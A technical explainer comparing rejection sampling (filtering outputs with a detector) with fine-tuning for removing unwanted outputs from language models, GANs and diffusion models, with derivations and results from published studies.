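# Rejection sampling for removing unwanted outputs from generative models, and how it compares with fine-tuning

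## How rejection sampling removes outputs, and what it preserves

Rejection sampling draws random samples from one probability distribution by drawing from another and discarding some of the draws. John von Neumann used it in the early days of computing, and it is still a standard statistical tool. Applied to a generative model, it is a simple way to keep a class of unwanted outputs from reaching anyone. A program draws an output from the model, tests it, and draws another if it fails, leaving the model itself unchanged. The main alternative, fine-tuning, trains the model further so that it produces the unwanted outputs less often.

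A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new items resembling them, such as texts, pictures or molecules. A language model builds a text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Image models typically start from random noise and turn it into a picture. Because of this randomness, the same request yields different outputs on different runs, and we can treat the model as a probability distribution p that gives each possible output y a probability p(y). Training examples also contain material that nobody wants repeated, and the model reproduces some of it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, mention offensive, biased, harmful and dishonest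 text. The unwanted rate, δ, is the share of outputs that are truly unwanted.

A detector determines which outputs pass. It can be a search for a forbidden word, a second neural network that recognizes violent images, or a program that checks whether a mathematical proof is valid. If the detector produces a score, the operator picks a threshold to turn it into a yes or no.

Fine-tuning starts from the same trained model, called the base model, and adjusts its weights. These are the millions or billions of numbers that determine the model's probabilities. Developers either train the model on examples of good outputs or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards some of the model's outputs and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

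### Draw, test, draw again

The algorithm is short:

1. Draw an output y from the base model.
2. Run the detector on y.
3. If the detector accepts y, return it. Otherwise discard y and go back to step 1.

Suppose the detector accepts a share A of all draws. The chance that the procedure returns some particular acceptable output y on the first draw is p(y). To return y on the second draw it must first fail once, which gives (1−A)·p(y), and on the third draw (1−A)²·p(y). Adding up all the possibilities gives

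p(y) · [1 + (1−A) + (1−A)² + …] = p(y)/A.

So the returned outputs follow a new distribution g, called the filtered distribution, with g(y) = p(y)/A for every output the detector accepts and g(y) = 0 for every output it rejects. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works, so an operator can sample from g exactly without seeing the weights or computing p(y), as long as they can keep drawing outputs from the model.

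The running time of rejection sampling is uncertain. The number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/A, and the chance of k failures in a row is (1−A)ᵏ. With an acceptance rate of 98%, the average is 1.02 draws, and three straight failures happen eight times in a million. A low acceptance rate requires many more draws. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, asked for 30-token texts containing the string "amazing", and their base model produced one in about 435 draws. For strict formats such as program code, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, put the acceptance rate below 1% in many domains. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that no fixed number of draws guarantees a success. An operator can cap the number of draws and return nothing,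 or a refusal, when the cap is reached (abstention). The cap changes how often an answer is returned, but the returned answers still follow g.

Some of the waste can be avoided. The method of Parys and colleagues records every beginning of a text that cannot lead to a valid result and subtracts its probability from later draws, and the samples still follow g exactly. In one of their tests, which generated scripts to find bugs in database software, an older adaptive method still rejected over 99% of draws after 1,000 samples, while theirs rejected between 70% and 95% after 100. The method needs a detector that works on unfinished text. A grammar checker often does, but a classifier for harmful advice often doesn't, because the harm may depend on how the text ends.

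### The closest distribution that avoids the rejected outputs

Unlike a program that always returns the same harmless sentence, g avoids the rejected set while changing little else. Filtering divides every accepted output's probability by the same number A, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. Kim and colleagues give the example of a base model for which "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" is 100 times as likely as the same sentence with "Africa" in it. If both sentences pass the detector, the first is still exactly 100 times as likely after filtering.

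One can state the closeness precisely with the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. KL(q||p) is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the filtered distribution the ratio g(y)/p(y) equals 1/A wherever g puts any probability, so

KL(g||p) = −log A.

Now take any other distribution q that gives no probability to rejected outputs. On the accepted set p(y) = A·g(y), and substituting this into the definition gives

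KL(q||p) = KL(q||g) − log A.

The second term is the same for every q. The first is zero when q is g and positive otherwise, so g is the unique closest distribution to p among those that avoid the rejected set. This result depends on the direction of the divergence, because KL(p||g) is infinite for any filter that removes something, since p produces outputs that g never does.

A perfect detector rejects all the unwanted outputs and nothing else, so the acceptance rate A is 1−δ and the expected number of draws, 1/A, is 1/(1−δ). The divergence KL(g||p) is −log(1−δ), or about 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when δ is 2%. The expected number of draws therefore equals e raised to the power KL(g||p). *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) likewise describes the running time as exponential in the divergence.

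A second measure, total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Filtering moves probability δ from the unwanted outputs to the rest, so the distance is exactly δ. If δ = 2% and a single output is equally likely to come from the filtered or the unfiltered model, someone who sees it can guess which model produced it with at most 51% accuracy.

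Filtering can reduce fidelity, the quality of single outputs, by making flaws that the detector isn't looking for more common. If the filter discards a fraction δ of outputs, the share with any such flaw rises by a factor of at most 1/(1−δ), which happens when none of the discarded outputs have the flaw. For example, if 5% of the base model's images have six-fingered hands and the filter discards 2% of images, at most 5.1% of the filtered images have them. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*: rejection sampling that accepts at least one draw in K can produce a distribution if and only if its density is nowhere more than K times the base model's. When δ is small, the bound therefore guarantees that filtering makes no flaw much more common. When δ is 70%, the factor is 3.3, so the guarantee is much weaker.

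Rejection sampling leaves accepted outputs unchanged, which protects good ones but doesn't improve flawed ones. A slightly blurred picture that passes the test stays slightly blurred. If the base model gives the false sentence about potatoes 100 times the probability of the true one, and the detector detects only insults, the filtered model keeps the same 100 to 1 ratio. Average quality can still rise because the filter removes bad outputs.

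These results hold when the test applies to the whole output. Many systems instead enforce rules one token at a time, removing forbidden tokens from the options before each choice. This is faster and still enforces the rule, but the resulting distribution isn't g. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a ban on the word "malaria". A text that begins by saying that a growing number of mosquitoes raises the risk of something would probably have continued with that word. Such beginnings become rarer under g because most of their continuations fail the test. Token deletion leaves them as common as before, so the model has to finish the sentence with some other disease. Lipkin and colleagues give a more extreme example from earlier work, in which a limit of five letters per word can lead a model to write "a 30-yr fixed mortg", which has no sensible continuation.

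### Where diversity goes

Diversity is how much of the range of acceptable outputs a system still produces. Suppose an image model produces ten types of picture equally often. Its entropy, a standard measure of variety, is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. If an operator uses a perfect detector to remove one type, the other nine each rise from 10% to 11.1% of the output, and entropy falls to log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. This loss is intended, so a comparison of diversity between a filtered model and its base model should count only further losses as damage.

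False alarms can also reduce diversity. Suppose a detector meant to remove pictures of weapons also rejects every picture of a kitchen, because kitchens have knives in them. Eight types remain and entropy drops to 3.0 bits. The false alarm rate α, the share of acceptable outputs that the detector rejects, is one in nine, and variety is lost because all the mistakes fall on one type. If the detector instead wrongly rejected one in nine pictures of every acceptable type, the operator would need some extra draws but would lose no variety across types, since all nine would shrink by the same proportion and the rescaling would restore them. The overall false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to lost diversity unless one also knows which outputs were wrongly rejected.

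The last source of loss is ranking. A system can draw several outputs and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n, instead of accepting or rejecting each one. If the nine acceptable types each have a different score and the system returns the best of four draws, the top-scoring type makes up 38% of the output, compared with 11% under the plain filter, and the lowest-scoring type appears once in 6,561 outputs on average. Entropy is about 2.27 bits, equivalent to fewer than five equally common types, although the system has ruled out none of the nine. Ranking loses this variety because it favors the higher-scoring of two outputs even when a yes-or-no test would accept both.

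*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates the classical result that if the chance of accepting an output rises exponentially with its score, the accepted outputs follow exactly the base distribution reweighted by that exponential. The operator chooses how strongly the score counts. In practice, a strong preference makes acceptance rare, which the paper gives as the reason people use methods that always keep a fixed fraction of draws.

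### When the detector makes mistakes

Real detectors also let unwanted outputs through. Call the share they let through the miss rate, β. A draw passes either because it is unwanted and the detector misses it, with probability δβ, or because it is acceptable and the detector raises no false alarm, with probability (1−δ)(1−α). Hence

A = δβ + (1−δ)(1−α).

The residual rate, the share of accepted outputs that are unwanted all the same, is the first term divided by the whole:

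residual rate = δβ/A.

For example, the same fairly good detector, with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 2%, could filter base models that produce unwanted outputs at different rates.

| Unwanted rate δ | Acceptance rate A | Expected draws | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.1% | 1.04 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 88.7% | 1.13 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 70.1% | 1.43 | 2.1% |
| 70% | 32.9% | 3.04 | 10.6% |

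Many uses can tolerate three draws per output, but usually not an output stream in which one item in ten is unwanted. With this detector, leakage therefore becomes a problem well before the amount of computation does. Filtering multiplies the odds of an unwanted output by β/(1−α), here about one twentieth, whatever the odds were to start with. Odds of 2 to 98 fall to about 0.1 to 100, but odds of 70 to 30 fall only to about 12 to 100. To get the residual rate at δ = 70% down to 0.1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.04%, more than a hundred times lower than the current one.

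Rejection sampling also raises the probability of each unwanted output that the detector misses. The increase is the same factor 1/A that applies to good outputs, so at δ = 70% a missed output appears three times as often as it would without a filter. This hardly matters if the misses are scattered randomly, because the total number of unwanted outputs still falls, but if they are all of one kind, that kind becomes more common. Kim and colleagues name this dependence on the detector as the main limitation of their method, which enforces the detector's test perfectly even though the test may not match what people want.

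### One acceptance rate for each prompt

So far δ and A have been single numbers, which suits an image generator that takes no prompts. Most current models take prompts, and each prompt x has its own output distribution, unwanted rate and acceptance rate A(x). After a rejection, the program has to draw again for the same prompt, even if A(x) is low.

The average number of draws needed can vary widely across prompts. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) tested language models on theorems, using a proof checker as a practically faultless detector. They classed a problem as easy if at least 80% of attempts passed, medium if between 20% and 80% did, and hard if fewer than 20% did. An easy problem therefore takes at most 1.25 draws on average, while a hard one takes more than five, with no upper limit.

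When unwanted outputs are concentrated in a few prompts, filtering can fail to reduce their overall rate, even though it takes more draws. Consider two systems that each have an average unwanted rate of 2% and use the detector from the table. In the first, every prompt has a 2% chance of an unwanted output, and filtering reduces this to 0.1%. In the second, 98 prompts in 100 never produce an unwanted output and the other two always do. For those two, the only outputs that can pass are the 5% that the detector misses, so the program draws 20 times on average and always returns an unwanted output. The rate across all prompts therefore stays at 2%. The average number of draws across all prompts is only 1.4, which is unlikely to raise concern.

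The second system does better if it stops after a fixed number of draws. With a cap of four, a bad prompt leads to an unwanted output 18.5% of the time and to no answer otherwise. Returning no answer is the right result when the model has no acceptable output to give. A low average rate of unwanted outputs is therefore weak evidence that rejection will work. Its success also depends on whether those outputs are spread thinly over many prompts or concentrated on a few, and users who want harmful material will look for the few.

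### How fine-tuning differs

In theory, fine-tuning can aim for nearly the same distribution as rejection sampling. A common fine-tuning method rewards the model for acceptable outputs and penalizes KL divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum of this objective is the base distribution reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Kruszewski and colleagues add that with a yes-or-no reward, this optimum approaches g as the penalty shrinks toward zero. With no penalty at all, the objective no longer protects variety, so a model that always produces the same acceptable output scores as well as any other.

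The differences arise during training. Training of this kind minimizes the divergence from the model to the target, which penalizes the model heavily for producing outputs the target excludes and only lightly for omitting outputs it contains. Kruszewski and colleagues measured the effect on a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. After training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model solved far more of 200 unseen problems at the first attempt, but the base model solved more when each had sixteen attempts per problem. Many problems that the base model had solved some of the time became unsolvable within the same number of attempts, and on one problem the trained model wrote the same proof sixteen times. That run had no KL penalty. With a strong one, only three problems became unsolvable, but fewer became easy. The filtered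 distribution by definition keeps every valid proof that the base model could find.

Fine-tuning also never brings the probability of an output all the way to zero, as Kim and colleagues note, and they prove that in general no amount of it can match g exactly. Where the removed probability goes is a bigger problem in practice. A filter spreads it over the accepted outputs in proportion, so if a model answers "No" 85% of the time, removing the answer "Never" can raise "Yes" by a factor of at most 1.18. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to get a similar result by training. They used DPO, a method that widens the gap in probability between a preferred answer and a rejected one, to teach a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never". The gap widened, but both probabilities fell. "No" went from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers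 that gained. The same thing happened with training meant to make a model safer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of a set of unsafe requests before it was trained to prefer refusals, and 33.4% afterwards. Razin and colleagues trace the effect to training pairs whose two answers the model represents too similarly. Leaving those pairs out prevented the failure, which a filter over the same model could not have produced.

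Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers to unrelated prompts, because every prompt runs through the same weights. Filtering leaves answers unchanged wherever the detector accepts everything the model says, as it might for cooking, because A(x) is then 1. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a fine-tuned model forgets of its other tasks. In a small network trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, a single curve fitted both reinforcement learning and training on examples. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), language models that had first been trained for safety scored lower on both safety and helpfulness as further training on school mathematics problems moved them away from their starting point. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation,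 with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, and in some comparisons a larger divergence did not go with more forgetting.

Fine-tuning isn't limited by the factor of 1/(1−δ), which makes it risky but also lets it turn outputs that the base model would hardly ever produce into common ones. It doesn't always go that far. On one sample problem, all the proofs that Kruszewski and colleagues examined after training already had high probability under the base model. But even shifting probability among outputs that the base model already produces can make a one-in-435 event happen on the first or second try, whereas rejection alone would need an average of 435 draws.

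## Image GANs: filtering compared with retraining the generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an image model made of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given picture is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real pictures from generated ones and adjusting the generator so that its pictures get higher scores. After training, users normally keep the generator and discard the discriminator. Many GANs take no prompt, so a single rate of unwanted outputs, δ, applies to the whole model. This makes it easy to compare a filter with further training.

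### Training the generator to avoid a set of images

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, proposed a way to fine-tune a trained GAN so that it stops producing a chosen set of images, the redaction set. Their target is the distribution of the real training data with that set removed and the rest rescaled. A filter starts from the base model's distribution, so it keeps the model's other flaws. Redaction can correct some of those flaws because it continues training the generator with real images.

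A developer can describe the redaction set with example images, a validity test that returns yes or no for any output (as a compiler does for program code), or a classifier that returns a probability, combined with a threshold. A filter would use the same validity test or classifier as its detector, so redaction in those two cases still needs a good detector and misses whatever the detector misses. But redaction runs the detector during training instead of every time the generator produces an image.

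In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator learns to give real pictures high scores and generated pictures low ones. Redaction takes the unwanted images out of the real pile and puts them in the fake pile, so that the fakes follow the mixture

λ · (the generator's distribution) + (1−λ) · (a distribution over the redaction set),

with λ between 0.8 and 0.95 in the experiments. The discriminator learns to score unwanted images low however realistic they look, and the generator moves away from them because training pushes it toward high scores. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that at the exact optimum the generator has the target distribution and never produces an unwanted image.

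The training procedure depends on how the developer defines the set of unwanted images. With a validity test, the program draws images from the current generator, adds the ones that fail the test to the redaction set, trains for a while and repeats. This concentrates the training on unwanted images that the model produces. With a classifier, the program lowers the discriminator's score for every image the classifier scores below the threshold, by a larger amount when the classifier is more confident.

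The base models were small GANs trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Kong and Chaudhuri removed zeros from a model of handwritten digits (MNIST) and airplanes from two models of small color photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL-10). They then generated 50,000 images from each model and used a label classifier to count the unwanted ones. The ranges in the table cover the three ways of describing the unwanted set. The last column gives the number of draws per image a filter with a perfect detector would need.

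| Dataset | Unwanted rate before | Unwanted rate after | Extra epochs | Quality score before and after | Draws with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 0.005–0.008% | 8 | Inception Score 7.82, then 7.16–7.20 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13% | 0.8–1.2% | 30 | FID 36.2, then 33.2–34.8 | 1.15 |
| STL-10 | 6.2% | 0.08–0.12% | 40 | FID 79.1, then 77.0–77.8 | 1.07 |

The Inception Score is high when a classifier can label each image confidently and the labels vary from image to image. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. Redaction reduced quality little or not at all by these scores, although the before and after scores aren't strictly comparable because the reference set of real images loses a class too. On MNIST, the highest possible Inception Score equals the number of classes, so removing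 one of the ten digits lowers the maximum by 10%. The actual score fell by 8%.

These experiments compare redaction with deleting training data, not with a filter. A filter using the same label classifier would have brought the measured unwanted rate to exactly zero, because the same classifier would do both the filtering and the measuring, but it would have needed 7% to 15% more draws. Redaction also did worse on some classes, such as cats on CIFAR-10, which went from 15.8% of the output to between 2.5% and 3.5%. Stronger redaction lowers image quality. In the classifier version for airplanes, λ = 0.95 left 4.3% airplanes with an FID of 26.9, while λ = 0.8 left 1.3% with an FID of 33.7. Moving a filter's threshold trades misses against false alarms but doesn't degrade the images that pass.

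The filter's advantage is larger when the unwanted images are rare. Kong and Chaudhuri tried to remove two kinds of image from the output of a celebrity-face model: blurry faces with black hair, and faces with brown hair and eyeglasses. Together these made up 0.17% of the output. After five epochs of redaction, between 25% and 40% of them remained. A filter that missed only 5% of them would discard about one draw in 600.

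Redaction looks more useful for improving image quality overall. Some GAN images resemble several objects at once, and Kong and Chaudhuri trained a CIFAR-10 generator to avoid them. The rate of these images fell only from 2.3% to 1.7%, but FID improved from 36.2 to 26.6. The two FID scores are comparable here because none of the training images were of the unwanted kind. Thirty more epochs of training may account for part of the gain. Filtering out 2.3% of the images is unlikely to improve FID that much.

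### Why deleting the training images may not be enough

A more obvious remedy is to delete the unwanted images from the training data and train again. Kong and Chaudhuri give a small example in which this fails. Their data are 80 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and values beyond 1.5 in either direction are unwanted. The model is a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the data. Deleting the unwanted numbers and refitting the curve makes it narrower, but its tails still reach well past 1.5. With unlimited data, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.74, and the share of unwanted outputs falls from 13.4% to 4.3%. A second round of deletion would change nothing, because the data no longer contain any unwanted values.

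A bell curve assigns some probability to every value, including values far from any training data. The goal of redaction is the original curve with its tails cut off. A filter produces that distribution exactly, while fine-tuning can produce it only if the model is flexible enough to represent a curve without tails, which a bell curve cannot do.

Deletion also left many unwanted images. For each class on CIFAR-10, Kong and Chaudhuri deleted the training images of that class and similar ones, then trained a new model for 200 epochs. Deer made up 16.8% of the original model's output, 10.1% after deletion and 1.6% after 30 epochs of redaction. Some of the remaining deer may be other animals that the label classifier mistook for deer, but that problem affects both methods. For flaws that come from the model itself, such as blur, there may be nothing to delete. No CIFAR-10 training image failed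 the test for ambiguous objects, so deletion would have removed nothing and retraining would have produced the same model.

### The cost of the detector and the control of the sampler

Kong and Chaudhuri give two reasons for not simply using a filter. The detector takes up memory and time for as long as the model is in use, and a developer who hands the model to someone else can't make the recipient run the filter.

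How serious the first objection is depends on how long the detector takes compared with generating a sample. Verine and colleagues timed a toy generator that produces points in a plane. It took 0.03 seconds to produce 2,500 points without a filter and 0.45 seconds with one, although the filter needed only two and a half times as many draws. Most of the extra time therefore went into scoring the points. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Fidelity and Diversity of Deep Generative Models via Pseudo Density*, timed StyleGAN2, a much larger generator that makes face images of about a million pixels each. It needed 13 seconds per thousand images without a filter, 26 seconds with a filter that should accept about half of the images, and 60 seconds with one that should accept about a fifth. Practically all of that increase came from generating images that were then discarded, so the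 detector itself added almost no time.

Redaction also requires compute up front. Thirty epochs of training on CIFAR-10 without airplanes process 1.35 million real images and at least as many generated ones. A filter for airplanes discards about 0.15 images for every image it returns, so it would have to return about nine million images before it had discarded 1.35 million. A slow detector would make redaction worthwhile sooner, but a training step takes more compute than generating an image, which would make it worthwhile later.

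Kong and Chaudhuri are right that a filter gives a developer no control once someone else has the weights. The recipient can sample from the generator directly, which may only require deleting a line of code. But the recipient can also train the weights further. Work on language and image models in 2025 and 2026 has broadly found that removal by fine-tuning is often shallow, and that a short round of further training can bring back much of the removed material. Redacting the weights before release therefore protects against a recipient who wouldn't bother to run a filter, but much less against one who wants the unwanted images. The objection to filtering doesn't apply to a developer who keeps the weights and sends out only finished images, because that developer controls the sampler.

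### Rejecting images for lack of realism

Rejection can also serve a broader purpose than removing one class, which is to make a GAN's whole output more realistic. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, used the discriminator as the detector. An ideal discriminator gives an image the score D = d/(d+p), where d is the image's probability in the real data and p is its probability under the generator. Rearranging this gives the ratio

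r = d/p = D/(1−D).

Let M be the highest ratio r of any image. If the program accepts each image with probability r/M, the accepted images follow p·r/M, which is proportional to d. The output therefore has exactly the distribution of the real data.

No real discriminator is ideal, and M is so large that almost no images pass. Among 20,000 generated images, 98.9% had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. Azadi and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores by a constant until a workable share of images passed, so the accepted images no longer exactly match the data distribution.

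"Discriminator Rejection Sampling" tested its method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with an improved version of a GAN called SAGAN. Rejection raised the Inception Score by 22%, from 62.36 to 76.08, and lowered FID by 8%, from 14.79 to 13.57, according to the results table (the abstract gives 13.75). The larger improvement in Inception Score is consistent with the rejected images being harder to assign to a category, because that score depends directly on how confidently a classifier labels each image.

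Azadi and colleagues accept images at random, with a probability that depends on the score, instead of using a fixed cutoff. They compared the two methods on artificial data with 25 clusters of points. Random acceptance raised the share of points near a cluster from 70% to 90% and kept every cluster that the generator had reached. A fixed cutoff with the same acceptance rate lost five clusters, and with a less thoroughly trained discriminator it lost all but four. The cutoff wrongly rejected many points, concentrated in particular clusters, just as the weapons detector wrongly rejected every kitchen. A detector for one unwanted class rejects only a few percent of the output, so it is much less likely to remove whole groups of acceptable images.

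### What a limited number of draws can achieve

Verine and colleagues worked out the best use of a limited number of draws. Let K be the average number of draws that the operator can afford for each returned image. Their rule, Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling, accepts an image with probability

min(c·r, 1),

where r is again the ratio between the image's probability in the real data and its probability under the generator. The program adjusts the constant c until the acceptance rate is 1/K. The images that the generator underproduces most always pass, and the others pass in proportion to r. The authors prove that no other rule with the same budget brings the output closer to the real data. This holds for a whole family of measures of distance, the f-divergences, which includes the KL divergence.

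Suppose that half of a generator's pictures show cats and half show dogs, while 80% of the real pictures show cats. The ratio r is then 1.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs. Accepting every cat and a quarter of the dogs would restore the real proportions, but it would take an average of 1.6 draws per accepted picture. If the average is limited to 1.25 draws, the rule accepts every cat and 60% of the dogs, so 62.5% of the output shows cats.

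A second theorem covers fidelity and diversity, which researchers on image models call precision and recall. In the definition Verine and colleagues use, a model has precision a at recall b if some distribution of pictures makes up a share a of the model's output and a share b of the real data. At any given recall, a budget of K draws per picture multiplies the achievable precision by K, up to 100%. If a generator has 40% precision at 50% recall, two draws per picture raise its precision to 80% at the same recall.

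The theorem assumes exact ratios. On a grid of 25 clusters, with ratios estimated by a discriminator, a budget of 2.6 draws raised precision from 55.8% to 92.5% and kept recall at 100%. Discriminator Rejection Sampling reached 89.9% precision with about the same number of draws.

Light filtering can't improve general quality much. A filter that discards 2% of the output can make any remaining image at most about 1.02 times as common, so it can multiply precision by at most about 1.02. Filtering also can't add images that the generator never produces, however much output it discards.

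If the output will be filtered, it makes sense to train the generator for breadth and leave precision to the filter. Verine and colleagues fine-tuned BigGAN, a larger GAN, so that its output would be close to the real data after rejection with a budget of two draws. They compared it with the original model, also after rejection. On celebrity faces, the fine-tuned model had higher recall (65.2% against 57.8%), lower precision (74.4% against 80.2%) and a much better FID (3.74 against 9.33). On ImageNet, recall rose from 34.3% to 46.2% and precision fell by less than one point. The two models also differed in their basic training loss, which may explain part of the gain. When they trained models of faces from scratch and kept that loss the same, training for rejection improved FID only from 6.33 to 5.42, and recall fell slightly.

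### Steering the same models by rejection and by fine-tuning

All these gains require a score that tracks realism, and a discriminator's score doesn't always do so. Li and colleagues tried Discriminator Rejection Sampling on StyleGAN2 and got about the same precision and recall, with a slightly worse FID (2.95, against 2.79 without it). Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, tried the method on text. They trained discriminators on sentences from a fixed language model and rejected the sentences with low scores. Even the best discriminator from a search of 100 trials brought no useful gain in quality or diversity, and they advise against the method.

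Li and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a score they call pseudo-density. They used a pretrained network to extract features from each real image, then used those features to measure how far the image lies from its nearest neighbors among the other real images. Images with closer neighbors get a higher density. They then trained a small network to predict this density for any new image. Typical-looking images score higher than unusual or malformed ones.

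The same score can steer a model in two ways. To raise fidelity by rejection, the program accepts every image above a threshold and accepts those below it with probability 1/w. To raise fidelity by fine-tuning, it trains the GAN further on a selection of real images in which typical ones appear w times as often relative to the rest. Reversing the weights favors unusual images and so raises diversity. The results for StyleGAN2 on faces were as follows:

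| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.5% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning for fidelity | 81.1% | 38.7% |
| Rejection for fidelity | 82.5% | 39.7% |
| Both for fidelity | 87.2% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning for diversity | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Rejection for diversity | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| Both for diversity | 47.3% | 59.7% |

Rejection and fine-tuning produced nearly the same results. When both were set to favor fidelity, rejection came out about one point ahead, but this difference means little because the two methods used different thresholds and weights. Rejection reduced the base model's recall by a fifth, about as much as fine-tuning did. It can't protect diversity when unusual pictures receive lower scores.

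Fine-tuning for fidelity also worsened FID from 2.79 to 36.24, since a model that makes mostly typical faces no longer matches the variety of real ones. Much gentler fine-tuning, with a weight of 0.5, improved FID to 2.60.

Filtering and fine-tuning differed more in computing time than in results. If StyleGAN2's images are about as typical as real ones, the rejection setting for fidelity accepts 11% of them, so each accepted image takes nine draws, and a thousand take about two minutes instead of 13 seconds. Fine-tuning used 80,000 training images, which takes about 100 minutes at the speed Li and colleagues report, but afterwards the model needs only one draw per image. Fine-tuning would therefore take less total time than filtering within roughly 100,000 generated images, whereas for redacting airplanes on CIFAR-10 it would take millions of images to reach that point. Most of that difference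 arises because the filter rejects 89% of draws for the faces but 13% for the airplanes.

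## Diffusion models: removing unwanted images when they are rare and when they are common

A GAN produces a picture in a single pass, so a filter can act only on the finished result. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators, build a picture over dozens or hundreds of steps. Discarding a finished picture wastes all of those steps, but a detector can also influence the picture while it is forming. This third option is called guidance and, like rejection, does not change the model's weights.

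### Steering a picture while it forms

To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images and train a neural network to predict the added noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats. The models discussed below take 50 to 1,000 steps.

The network's prediction also indicates how to change the current image so that its probability rises fastest. Mathematically, this direction is the gradient ∇ log p(x). Suppose a detector gives each image x a probability r(x) of being acceptable. The goal is then a distribution proportional to p(x)·r(x), which is the filtered distribution g if r is always exactly 1 or 0. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the program can steer toward this goal by following

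∇ log p(x) + ω · ∇ log r(x),

with the guidance weight ω set to 1. The second term is the change that would raise the detector's score fastest. A weight above 1 steers harder, toward p·r^ω.

The formula is exact only if r is the probability, given the noisy image at each step, that the *finished* image will be acceptable. Developers can train a detector on noisy images to predict this probability. They can also apply an ordinary detector to the network's current estimate of the finished image, which is easier but has no mathematical guarantee. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance and several related methods as approximations to the same target distribution that differ mainly in how they predict the finished result.

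Rejection doesn't need to predict how an unfinished image will turn out, but it can be very slow when few images meet the condition. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) studies the related task of drawing images that fit a set of noisy measurements, and its rejection sampler takes time exponential in the number of measurements. Best-of-n also scores only finished images. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) generates several images together and uses the current best one to steer the others during generation. This gave the best result in 29 of 36 comparisons with ordinary best-of-n and a method that repeatedly selects among unfinished images.

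### Detectors from a few minutes of labelling

*Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) tested guidance with detectors trained on very few labels. A person looked through generated images and marked the unwanted ones. The researchers trained a small detector on these labels, used it to guide the unchanged diffusion model, and had people label the new images to measure how many unwanted ones remained.

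| Unwanted images | Rate before | Unwanted examples used | Labelling time | Rate with guidance | Rate with guidance and extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevens with a crossbar | 11.9% | 10 | under 2 minutes | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Churches with watermarks | 11.4% | 30 | about 3 minutes | 1.36% | 0.76% |
| "Broken" bedrooms | 12.6% | 100 | about 15 minutes | 4.56% | 1.36% |
| Photos of people with stray text | 23.7% | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 3.86% | 1.24% |
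| Fish with human faces | 68.6% | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 2.2% | 1.0% |

When unwanted images are rare, a batch of labels contains many good examples and few bad ones. For the first four tasks, Yoon and colleagues therefore trained five detectors, each on all the unwanted examples and an equally large random sample of the good ones. The final score is the product of the five scores, so one very low score is enough to mark an image as unwanted. On the churches, this ensemble left 1.36% of images with watermarks, compared with 3.02% for one of its members alone and 3.84% for a single detector trained on all the labels. The single detectors had five times the guidance weight, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come merely from adding up five gradients.

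The fish model, which generates pictures of tench, needed a different method because most of its training photographs show people holding up their catch. The researchers labelled ten images with faces and ten without, trained a detector, and used it to guide the model. They then labelled ten of each kind from the guided model's output, retrained the detector on all the labels, and repeated this once. The new examples showed the kinds of faces that the previous detector had missed. The share of images with faces fell to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. Collecting the same number of labels all at once worked less well. It left faces in 10.7% of images with two rounds' worth of labels and 6.8% with three.

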